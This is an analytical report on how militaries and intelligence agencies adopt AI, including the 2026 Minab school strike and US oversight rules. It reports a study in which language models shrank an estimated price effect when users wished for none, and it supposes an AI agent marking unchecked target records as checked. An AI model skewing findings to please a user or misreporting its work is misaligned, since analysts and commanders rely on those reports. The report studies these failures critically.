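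There is less evidence about China's civilian security services. Researchers at a university close to the arms industry used Anthropic's Claude to generate training data for a model that monitors social media. In February 2025 OpenAI banned several accounts whose users said they were building a tool to send the Chinese authorities reports on protests abroad.

### How far to trust these sources

Contracts are better evidence of adoption than requests, which show only that somebody wanted something. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from the same Georgetown University research centre as Probasco and colleagues, found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. But a contract can still produce something that nobody uses, as happened with the US Army's headsets.

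The closest thing to evidence of regular use is a claim by a seller, the Chinese data company TRS. It said in its report for 2024 that the customers for its open-source intelligence model included "multiple defense departments" and two military universities. Haver warns that such companies have a reason to exaggerate. TRS's whole open-source intelligence business brought in only about $3.4 million that year, which doesn't suggest wide use across the armed forces.

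Outsiders also have trouble checking the documents. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers left out references to individual documents because the material was sensitive. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of PLA documents asking for DeepSeek tools within six months. Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen tenders but could not verify all of those that Jamestown had seen, according to BusinessWorld. Secret purchases, which probably matter most to intelligence agencies, are missing from the public documents.

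Some of the researchers also argue for a policy. McFaul and Bresnick want tighter limits on American chip sales to China. They write that their work leaves "little doubt" that the PLA is moving quickly to deploy AI, but they also say that public documents do not support comprehensive claims about its adoption. The second statement is safer. Some Chinese military offices were very probably using language models by 2025, and intelligence units were at least experimenting with them. None of these studies gives a number of users to compare with the Pentagon's figures for GenAI.mil.

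### How Chinese writers see the race

Chinese military writers generally treat the United States as the military power to catch up with. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from early 2024 to mid-2025 and describe matching or surpassing the American military as the PLA's most ambitious goal. One professor at a military university hoped that AI would open a new "generational gap" with the forces of developed countries, this time in China's favour. PLA researchers also study how Americans use generative AI, which suggests that an agency can copy a rival's progress as well as fear it. In May 2024, one of them described a Pentagon trial in open-source intelligence, including the standards the software had to meet.

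This belief does not explain the timing very well. Xi set his mid-century goal long before DeepSeek was known, but requests for language models jumped when a good Chinese one became available.

China's leaders also don't fully trust their own officers, which gives them a reason to want AI that has little to do with competing with America. Probasco and colleagues think that the PLA sees decision-support software partly as a way to make up for weak commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, connects this to Xi's purges, which by January 2026 had removed five of the six officers he appointed to the top military commission in 2022.

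The PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, repeatedly says that software must not take over from commanders. Lim searched its articles for phrases that gave a human the final decision or the responsibility for it, and found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the warnings grew somewhat faster than the coverage. On New Year's Eve 2024 the paper wrote that AI should enhance human agency "rather than replacing" it, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Another article called AI's tendency to flatter its users a "severe threat", because a model that agrees with a commander's mistake could distort intelligence assessments (Liu, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*).

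Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences were just as blunt, warning in 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. Others at the academy, writing with civilian colleagues, said that current models produced too much fabricated information to be used directly in open-source intelligence. But they had adapted a model from the American company Meta for open-source intelligence, and claimed that it could support command decisions. An article from 2023 recommended introducing generative AI gradually and evaluating it afterwards. Gradual introduction is sensible, but a careful agency would also do some evaluation beforehand.

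Chinese writers also leave out some dangers. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of AI escaping human control or making a crisis escalate. Lim found that *PLA Daily* often discusses bad training data and increasingly mentions faked reports, but has never said that the purges might cause the faking. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to overstate his unit's readiness, and any software that relies on his reports will then overstate it too. More testing would not help much if the testers checked the software's results against the same false reports.

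### What American officials get right and wrong about China

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum said that competitors deploy AI with little regard for human oversight. China's official military writing says nearly the opposite. *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, shows only what the military is willing to say, and officers may behave differently, but a claim that they ignore human control needs evidence of what they do.

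The older American claim that China tests its AI less rigorously has better support, some of it from China. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Chinese defence experts worried about the PLA's weak standards for testing and evaluation. The study is some years old, and no good public evidence shows whether testing has improved since.

American estimates of the gap have also shifted. In 2025 a House committee said that the American lead in AI was probably closer to three months than to the usual estimate of 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The committee was comparing the quality of the models, which doesn't show whether intelligence analysts use them. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the same committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, a system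 that could do almost any intellectual task. The two countries may therefore be measuring their progress against different goals.

Probasco and colleagues accept that China trails in the most advanced models, but say that the American military could still fall behind in deployment and that the Pentagon should reform its purchasing in response to China's short contracts. They are responding to perceived rival progress, and their evidence is documents that, by their own account, do not reveal what the PLA adopted. Still, they want "responsible" adoption, and a small trial that ends after six months is a cheap way to find out what fails. If the Pentagon copied only that part of the Chinese approach, it could move faster without fielding anything prematurely.

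### The ARTEX break-ins

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called ARTEX to break into several US agencies. According to Pavithran (2026), in *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the report linked ARTEX to suspected intrusions into the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Earlier reports had described a breach of a CIA system for analysing open-source intelligence. Osiris does similar work, but Pavithran does not name the breached system.

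The details are uncertain. The headline of the Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* mentions classified systems, but the Reuters story underneath refers only to sensitive networks. Reuters said it could not verify the New York Times report. An American official told the Associated Press that the CIA system was unclassified and that the problem had been fixed. Investigators have not established whether the hackers took anything especially sensitive. China denies involvement.

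The FBI had warned about ARTEX on 13 November. It said the tool automates the stages of an attack, from scouting a network to stealing data, and that intruders had sometimes gained privileged access in less than three hours. The alert did not mention China or the breaches at US agencies. Microsoft separately found a China-aligned group using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, but nobody has shown that it was the same group.

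If the officials are right, these attacks are better evidence of Chinese progress than any patent, because the hackers used AI against real targets and got in. But they are weak evidence that China has better AI than the United States, because ARTEX is open-source and anyone can download it. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet.

Hackers can also tolerate unreliable AI more easily than analysts can. A failed attempt does them little harm, and they know at once whether they have broken in. An analyst may not learn for months that a model invented a source. Chinese intelligence agencies could therefore be very good at AI-assisted hacking while their analysts struggle with the same false answers as everyone else.

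The break-ins became known too late to explain the American orders of January and June 2026, though they may well influence the next ones. They give agencies a strong reason to adopt AI quickly for finding and repairing weaknesses in government networks, but little reason to rush new tools to analysts. Each tool that holds an agency's data is another system to defend, and one of the breached systems was itself an analysis tool.

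### Israel after October 2023

Hamas and Hezbollah had no AI that Israel needed to match, but the Israeli army used Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to strike, in the eleven-day Gaza war of 2021. It used such tools on a much larger scale after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published an account in which six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, an AI system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000. Some said that early in the war they had spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, which, if true, means human review was the safeguard that suffered most. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

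Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, also built a language model from intercepted Arabic conversations, according to a March 2025 investigation by the Guardian with the same two magazines. The work sped up after the Hamas attack, when reservists from technology companies joined the unit. Engineers were still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether it had been deployed. The army also bought more from American companies. The Associated Press found that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI services in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than just before the attack.

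Israel already had AI tools for targeting, and war greatly increased their use, just as the fighting with Iran increased the use of Maven.

### Ukraine and Russia

Ukrainian volunteers and soldiers began building Delta, a digital map that combines reports from drones, satellites and people on the ground, after Russia's first invasion in 2014. Units relied on it throughout 2022, but the government did not formally approve it for the armed forces until February 2023. Before that approval, hackers sent Delta's users fake security updates containing malware. Using Delta before the state had finished approving it resembles premature adoption. Soldiers could at least check whether Russian tanks were where the map showed them, and waiting for approval might have lost them territory.

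Software now helps states watch their rivals. In 2024 Ukraine's defence ministry said that an AI system was identifying about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in drone video.

Ukraine also has the best example here of a rival's technology driving the pace of adoption. Russian jamming cut the radio link between drones and their pilots, so Ukrainian engineers added software that could keep a drone on its target for the last part of the flight. The Ukrainians knew that Russian jamming had improved because their drones were crashing, so they didn't need an intelligence estimate. In the 1950s, by contrast, American officials had to guess how many bombers Moscow was building.

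Russia has made less progress with military AI during the same war. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but that belief alone did not give his army much useful AI. Sanctions made advanced chips harder to get, and many programmers left the country after the 2022 invasion. Russia caught up in some areas. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence examined a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that seemed able to find targets on its own using an American-designed Nvidia processor.

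### Britain

Britain's intelligence chiefs spoke about rivals much as American ones did, although Britain was not fighting a major war. In November 2021 Richard Moore, then head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said that adversaries were pouring money and ambition into mastering AI. In 2023 he said that his staff used AI with large data sets to help disrupt the flow of weapons to Russia. In September 2024 he and the CIA's director, William Burns, wrote in a joint article that both services used generative AI for tasks such as summarising and coming up with ideas.

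The agencies had also asked for looser rules, arguing that the safeguards on large sets of personal data made it too hard to train AI. In 2024 Parliament created lighter rules for data that people would not expect to be private, such as material already published, though judges kept a role in approving its use. This reduced oversight, but Parliament debated and passed the change in public, whereas the NSA's programme after 2001 was secret.

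Britain looked to friendly countries when planning its targeting systems. In its June 2025 defence review, the government drew heavily on lessons from Ukraine and promised more than £1 billion for a network linking sensors to weapons by 2027. That spring NATO, to which Britain belongs, had bought a version of Maven after a procurement process of only six months. An ally's example can shorten the search for a product, and perhaps some of the testing, but a system that works for American staff with American data may not suit other countries.

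### War, rivals and allies compared

| Country | Rival's AI | Major war | Examples from abroad | What it adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Sees the United States as ahead | No | Studies American practice | Many trials; extent of regular use unknown |
| Israel | Hamas and Hezbollah far behind | From October 2023 | American companies supplied services | Targeting tools, some before the war |
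| Ukraine | Strong Russian jamming | Throughout from 2022 | Western companies and advisers | Battlefield map, video analysis, drone guidance |
| Russia | Sees the West as a rival | Throughout from 2022 | Imported parts | Some drone guidance, mostly later |
| Britain | Fears hostile states' progress | No | United States, NATO and Ukraine | Summaries and data analysis; targeting network planned |

An active war is the best predictor of early adoption of tools that help find and strike targets. Israel and Ukraine used such tools widely while Britain was still planning and China was, as far as outsiders can tell, still experimenting. Russia's slower progress suggests that a country at war also needs engineers, chips and a working product. In both China and the United States, commercial release dates predict the adoption of language models in offices better than wars do.

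A rival's technology seems to affect what a country builds more than how soon it builds it. China wants to find American ships, and Ukraine wants drones that survive jamming. The comparison covers only five countries, though, and may exaggerate the effect of war, because journalists and captured equipment reveal far more about armies that are fighting than about others.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* calls the idea that war pushes armies towards unsafe AI "plausible but highly conditional". The effect depends on how much speed or capability an army would lose by choosing a safer system, and on how strongly soldiers prefer reliable equipment. Ukrainian pilots have good reason to stop using a drone that keeps missing. An officer who approves names from a list has less reason to complain about its mistakes, because they harm people on the other side.

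## 2024 to 2026: how reliable AI is in intelligence and targeting work

Analysts often can't tell when a language model's output has misled them, so an agency has to test its tools to measure how often they fail. Whether agencies adopted today's tools too early depends on the test results and on what staff use each tool for.

### How a leading question changes the answer

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested whether fourteen language models would interpret the same data differently to suit the person asking. Allen and Peterson invented five years of price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. After a merger, prices rose gradually by 8 percent in cardiology, 10 percent in maternity and 7 percent in emergency care, while the merger had no effect in three other departments. Seasonal swings, random shocks and missing entries hid the pattern, so a model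 needed proper statistical methods to find it.

Each model received the records with one of three requests. The neutral request was to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show that" and ended with either the claim that hospitals raise prices or the claim that they do not. Allen and Peterson ran each request 30 times on most models and 15 times on Google's, which cost more. They then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, bringing the total to 2,160 answers.

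They measured accuracy by how far a model's estimate for each department was from the true figure when the request was neutral. To score how easily a model was swayed, they took the drop in its estimate when the user wanted to find no increase and divided it by the neutral estimate. A model that estimated a 4 percent rise when asked neutrally and 1 percent when asked to show no rise would score 0.75. A score of 0 means the wording made no difference, and 1 means the estimated increase disappeared.

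The models that were most accurate under the neutral request were often the most easily swayed. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported a much smaller increase when the user hoped for none. Newer models tended to be more accurate and easier to sway than older ones. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can analyse data in many ways also has more ways to reach the answer its user seems to want. Training may add to this, because the people who rate answers during training sometimes prefer the ones they agree with.

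One objection is that "I want to show" is an instruction to argue a case, which a helpful assistant should follow. Allen and Peterson reply that a model could present the findings as favorably as possible without changing the numbers. They are right about the numbers, because an analyst would reasonably take them as findings.

The study's measure of stability ignores accuracy, so a model that always answered 20 percent, whatever the data, would get a perfect score. Some of the weaker models may look stable only because they are wrong however the user words the request, and an agency would gain nothing by choosing one of them. The companies have released new models since the study, and these may behave differently.

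Hospital prices are very different from troop movements, but intelligence officers also ask leading questions. An official convinced that a rival is gaining could ask a model to show this and receive a stronger case than the evidence supports. The official's false belief would then appear to be backed by analysis. Analysts can guard against this with little effort by asking the question neutrally, then with wording that favors each answer, and checking whether the estimate changes.

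### Errors an agency can tolerate

An error does little harm if someone is likely to notice it before anyone acts on it. A search tool that finds 90 of 100 relevant reports greatly helps an analyst who would otherwise have had time to find only 30, and who reads each report before using it. The same tool is unsafe if the analyst relies on it to confirm that no report mentions an attack, because one of the ten it missed could mention one.

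Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects in images about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since. Even the old version could help with drone video that nobody would otherwise watch, provided that a person checked what it flagged, but it would have been too unreliable to confirm that a building was empty.

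Errors are least acceptable in targeting, and speed makes even a good system dangerous. If a system identifies 99 percent of sites correctly and a military strikes 1,000 of them in a day without catching the mistakes, the military will hit about ten wrong sites. Using AI agents to check people's work is risky too. If an agent marks 1,000 target records as checked against recent photographs but has checked only 600, staff may stop looking at the other 400.

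### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had started sending the children home because of the war, but many parents had not yet arrived. After the first missile, the principal moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, and the second missile hit that part of the building.

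Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission gave the same totals in September. Iranian officials first announced 168 deaths, and some news reports still give 175 or more. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official total to 156, including the unborn child of a teacher. The lower count is more credible, partly because a government that wanted to exaggerate would be unlikely to reduce its own figure.

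On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike and that outdated targeting data might be the cause. The missiles were Tomahawks, which only American forces were firing in that war. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission had written to Washington three times without getting a reply.

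### How an old record became a target

The school building had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had also had a website for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the Pentagon's target data, still listed the building as part of the military site.

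One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders who chose targets. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's report on a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record.

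The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office, whose auditors examined NORAD's computers in 1981, pointed out long-standing problems with the system in 2020.

The military could still have caught the mistake, because the software that staff use to prepare targets showed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN report. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two people told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports the same sources' view that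 the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

CNN's sources are anonymous, and some may want to protect colleagues who maintained the records by blaming the commanders. But their account fits what the Los Angeles Times found about the database. It could also be checked, because the warnings and approvals should have left electronic records.

A separate, optional review called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It isn't clear whether Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did the vetting.

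The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have objected. Its programme to reduce civilian deaths had been growing until the spring of 2025, when, according to ProPublica, Hegseth made "lethality" the priority and the department forced out many of the programme's staff. A Bloomberg investigation in September 2026 found that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

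### What Maven did

Early reports suggested that AI had little to do with the choice of the school in Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explained that the base would have been on a list of fixed targets the military had compiled over decades. Maven's AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets. Claude, then part of the system, scanned and summarised documents.

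Bloomberg's later account gives Maven a larger role. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that the software used the old record, which labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day. The two accounts are compatible, since a program can recommend a site from a list that people wrote. Maven apparently repeated a human error in the record rather than mistaking the school for a barracks in an image.

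Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the same investigation and says that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. The title overstates the findings, because the sources also blamed the old data and the staff cuts. But if staff did expect this, their mistake would go beyond ordinary automation bias, because they were relying on a check that nobody was performing.

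Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people have missed. This suggests that such a check was feasible before the strike, though it doesn't prove that Palantir had promised one.

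Central Command has since tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could work well, because software can compare thousands of records with recent photographs and public maps. But the Pentagon's older figures for Maven show that software can misread images. Staff who ask a model to confirm that a site is military also risk the kind of agreement that Allen and Peterson measured. A sensible test would be to label known schools and hospitals as bases in a practice target list and count how many the staff and the software catch together.

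### Were people or AI at fault?

Albergotti argues that people made the mistake and that AI might have prevented it. A simple internet search could have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to check its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

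Bad records were a problem before Maven existed. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

Lawfare, another law and policy journal, says that the real problem is a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, with or without AI. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) answers that asking whether AI made a mistake is too narrow, because even if AI did not create the bad intelligence, it can spread existing failures by changing how much time people have to judge a target.

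American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Suppose that one record in 500 is dangerously out of date and nobody catches it. A military that strikes 100 targets would then make such a mistake in roughly one campaign in five. If it strikes 1,000, it should expect two mistakes per campaign. A military that uses software to strike ten times as many targets would have to cut the error rate in its records to a tenth to keep the number of mistakes the same.

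But slower work had not caught this error either. Staff had years to correct the record and reviewed the building more than once. Extra hours in February would have helped only if someone had used them to look at a recent photograph or search for the address.

The reported warnings make haste a convincing explanation. The targeting software had already flagged the intelligence as old, so staff could easily have known what to check. According to CNN's sources, commanders chose not to wait. People were therefore responsible for both the bad record and the decision to use it, though Maven probably made it easier to attack so many places before anyone had checked them.

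It is harder to say whether Maven was adopted too early. Units had used versions of it for eight years, and it had helped many of them combine information. Recommending hundreds of targets in a day to staff who may think it is also checking the intelligence is a different job, and on the available evidence Maven was adopted too early for it. No public test shows that Maven and its users could do this work safely, and the Pentagon had cut most of the specialists who could have overseen it.

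In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced civilian harm, which increased after the technology arrived. A larger number of strikes or looser rules for approving them could also explain the increase. Even so, officials who say that AI makes strikes more precise should be able to show evidence for it, and the figures from Somalia don't support them.

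### What the Pentagon has published

Hegseth announced a formal inquiry on 13 March. According to Cohen, the Pentagon gave it to a general from outside Central Command, and lawmakers say he submitted a first version of his report in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. He also said the inquiry had "correlated" the school strike with an American missile, the closest the military has come to admitting responsibility.

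A US official told CNN that the delay after April was necessary because the failures went back years and involved many people. That may be true of the full report, but two dozen senators had asked only for an unclassified account of what happened. President Trump, who had at first suggested Iran was to blame, said in July that he didn't think a conclusive report was possible. In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

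By early December, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, so the public has no official statement on what Maven recommended, who approved the target, or whether anyone vetted it. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but he did not claim to have seen the report.

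### The hurry came from the war

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone rushed the Minab strike because a rival was ahead in AI. Iran was not ahead, and the commanders' reported reason was that they needed targets for the start of the war. The deadline came from an order for a large opening assault in the last days of February.

The United States had also largely set this deadline itself. It and Israel began the war, so they had less reason to fire before checking everything than a country under attack may have. The target was also a building, which could not move. Waiting another day to strike it might have given people at the base time to leave, but that is a small military loss compared with the risk of hitting a school.

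China may have had some indirect influence. Hegseth signed his January memorandum on the AI race seven weeks before the strike, and commanders who read it might have felt safer skipping a check than missing a deadline. But the cuts to the civilian-harm teams came almost a year before the memorandum, and the faulty record was even older. Like the V-22 tests, Minab shows that hurry and weak oversight can lead to deaths even without a technological rival.

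### Why so few failures become public

The Minab strike became publicly known because missiles destroyed a school in daylight. Parents and rescuers filmed the ruins, and reporters could compare that footage and years of commercial satellite images of the building with what officials said.

Smaller mistakes get much less attention. In February 2024 an official at Central Command said Maven's software had helped identify targets for American strikes in Iraq and Syria, the first time the military had publicly linked it to particular strikes. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian death in a review it released without publicity. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

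Errors in secret assessments are harder for outsiders to detect than mistaken strikes, which leave visible damage. The American agencies publish how many AI users and projects they have, but not how often their models mislead analysts. The shortage of known failures is therefore weak evidence that the tools are reliable.

Officials can also discourage analysts from investigating strikes. After a noteworthy strike, DIA analysts almost always review all the available intelligence to work out what happened. As of early July, nobody had ordered that review for Minab. The US official who spoke to CNN said the formal inquiry had replaced it, while other sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time. Those other sources thought leaders were trying to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The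 agency's director at the time, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his job.

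## 1983 to 2026: testing rules and other limits within a state

Officials who report bad news may suffer for it, so honest testing depends partly on whom the testers work for. Before 1983 the American armed services largely judged their own weapons, and they usually wanted to buy the weapons they were testing. That year Congress created a separate office in the Pentagon, under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee the tests.

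The director answers to the secretary of defense and to Congress rather than to the services. The office approves the services' plans for testing major weapons, watches the tests and writes its own assessment. A service can't put a major weapon into full production until it has finished realistic tests and the director has reported on them. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, explains that such tests assess whether a weapon would be useful in combat, which it may not be even if it meets all its technical specifications.

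One of the office's first cases was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that the Army had rushed into production because it feared new Soviet helicopters that could attack its tanks from long range. Realistic tests in 1985 showed that the gun added little to the weapons the Army already had. Because of those results, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, before soldiers had to rely on it. The Army had already spent about $1.8 billion.

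### The 2025 staff cuts

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He wrote in his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that an internal review had found redundant functions that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected the reorganization to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

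The office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The land warfare team fell from 19 posts to four and recovered only to five, while the cyber team had nine of its original ten posts by January. The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, for several reasons, but it still had more programmes per civilian post than before.

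The office also lost outside help. CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research centre, had received notice that all its work for the office would end. GAO found that a stoppage on a support contract disrupted the testers' access to test data for about two months.

Staff told GAO that they now had too many programmes, or programmes they didn't know enough about, and that soldiers were more likely to receive weapons with unrecorded faults. GAO agreed that the cuts had reduced oversight, though staff may have exaggerated the damage because their office had lost two-thirds of its posts. Staff also worried that the services could avoid some tests by buying weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition.

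This is clear evidence that officials cut oversight, but weaker evidence that a rival's progress led them to do so. Hegseth's stated reasons were savings and speed, and he gave them more than seven months before he published his strategy for the AI race.

### A small team for responsible AI

The testing office's legal duties centre on major weapons, so it may never review a chatbot that the Pentagon buys by subscription. A different group oversees Responsible AI, the Pentagon's effort to make AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, traces this effort to ethical principles the department adopted in 2020 and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks.

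By April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of those tasks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The division responsible had filled three of its ten posts. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. In four cases, staff said that none of the system's requirements matched the Responsible AI rules. In three, they didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use. GAO said the ten cases can't represent the whole department.

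Some of this neglect predates the push for speed in 2026. The council that was supposed to settle Responsible AI problems stopped meeting in late 2024, under Biden, and met again only after August 2025. GAO linked the gap partly to other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that two documents setting out the powers of the Pentagon's chief AI office were still drafts in June 2024. Overseers can evidently fall behind because they are few and busy, even if no one decides to weaken them.

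### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had a special rule for autonomous weapons since November 2012. Directive 3000.09 defined them as weapons that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The Federation of American Scientists quotes its aim of reducing the chance and consequences of failures that could lead a weapon to attack an unintended target.

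The directive does not ban such weapons, but their designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some types also need approval from a panel of senior officials, and a 2023 update clarified which types, according to the Department of Defense. The panel reviews a weapon before formal development begins and again before soldiers receive it. The early review is useful because officials find it easier to stop a weapon before they have spent much on it.

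It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through it. The Pentagon may not have proposed any weapon that needed a review, or officials may have exempted one that did. The deputy secretary can waive most of the process "in cases of urgent military need".

An official who believed a rival was about to field the same weapon could argue that this was an urgent need that justified a waiver. U.S. law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, explain the reason and say how long it will last.

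The directive also misses much of the AI that agencies use. Maven recommends targets but a person approves the strike, so it falls outside the 2012 definition, even if that person spends very little time on each target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon. The killings in Minab support this, since the missile went where its operators sent it and the error was in the target record. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions instead. A very broad definition would require senior officials to review every planning tool, which would leave them less time for the dangerous ones.

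### The 2024 memorandum

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, but most AI in intelligence agencies isn't used in them. President Biden set wider rules in October 2024 in the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) and an accompanying framework.

Agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. They could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested it and trained staff were overseeing it. They also could not send out an intelligence report based solely on AI without warning readers. Under that last rule, the CIA could still have produced its first AI-written report, but with a warning to treat it with more care.

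For other risky uses, an agency had to write down the expected benefits and dangers, test the system in realistic conditions, have people outside the project check it, train the users and keep monitoring the results. Its chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct the agency's work.

Trump left NSM-25 in place for more than sixteen months. It was still formally in force when Hegseth called for faster adoption in January 2026 and when the missiles hit the school in February. Without published records of how agencies applied it, outsiders can't tell whether the rules failed or officials ignored them.

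### What Trump changed in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump cancelled NSM-25 and its guidance with a memorandum, NSPM-11. He gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and another group of officials 90 days to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. He also wanted plans for an AI test range, if Congress paid for it.

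In the memorandum published by the White House, Trump requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. He defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, "without failure, under given conditions". Testers can do little with this definition until someone sets the conditions and the acceptable number of failures, so the standard methods matter more. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses Trump of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

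The old rules ended immediately, but the replacement policy was not due until 3 September. Agencies were supposed to revise their own rules after receiving the new policy, so some agencies may have kept earlier safeguards during the gap.

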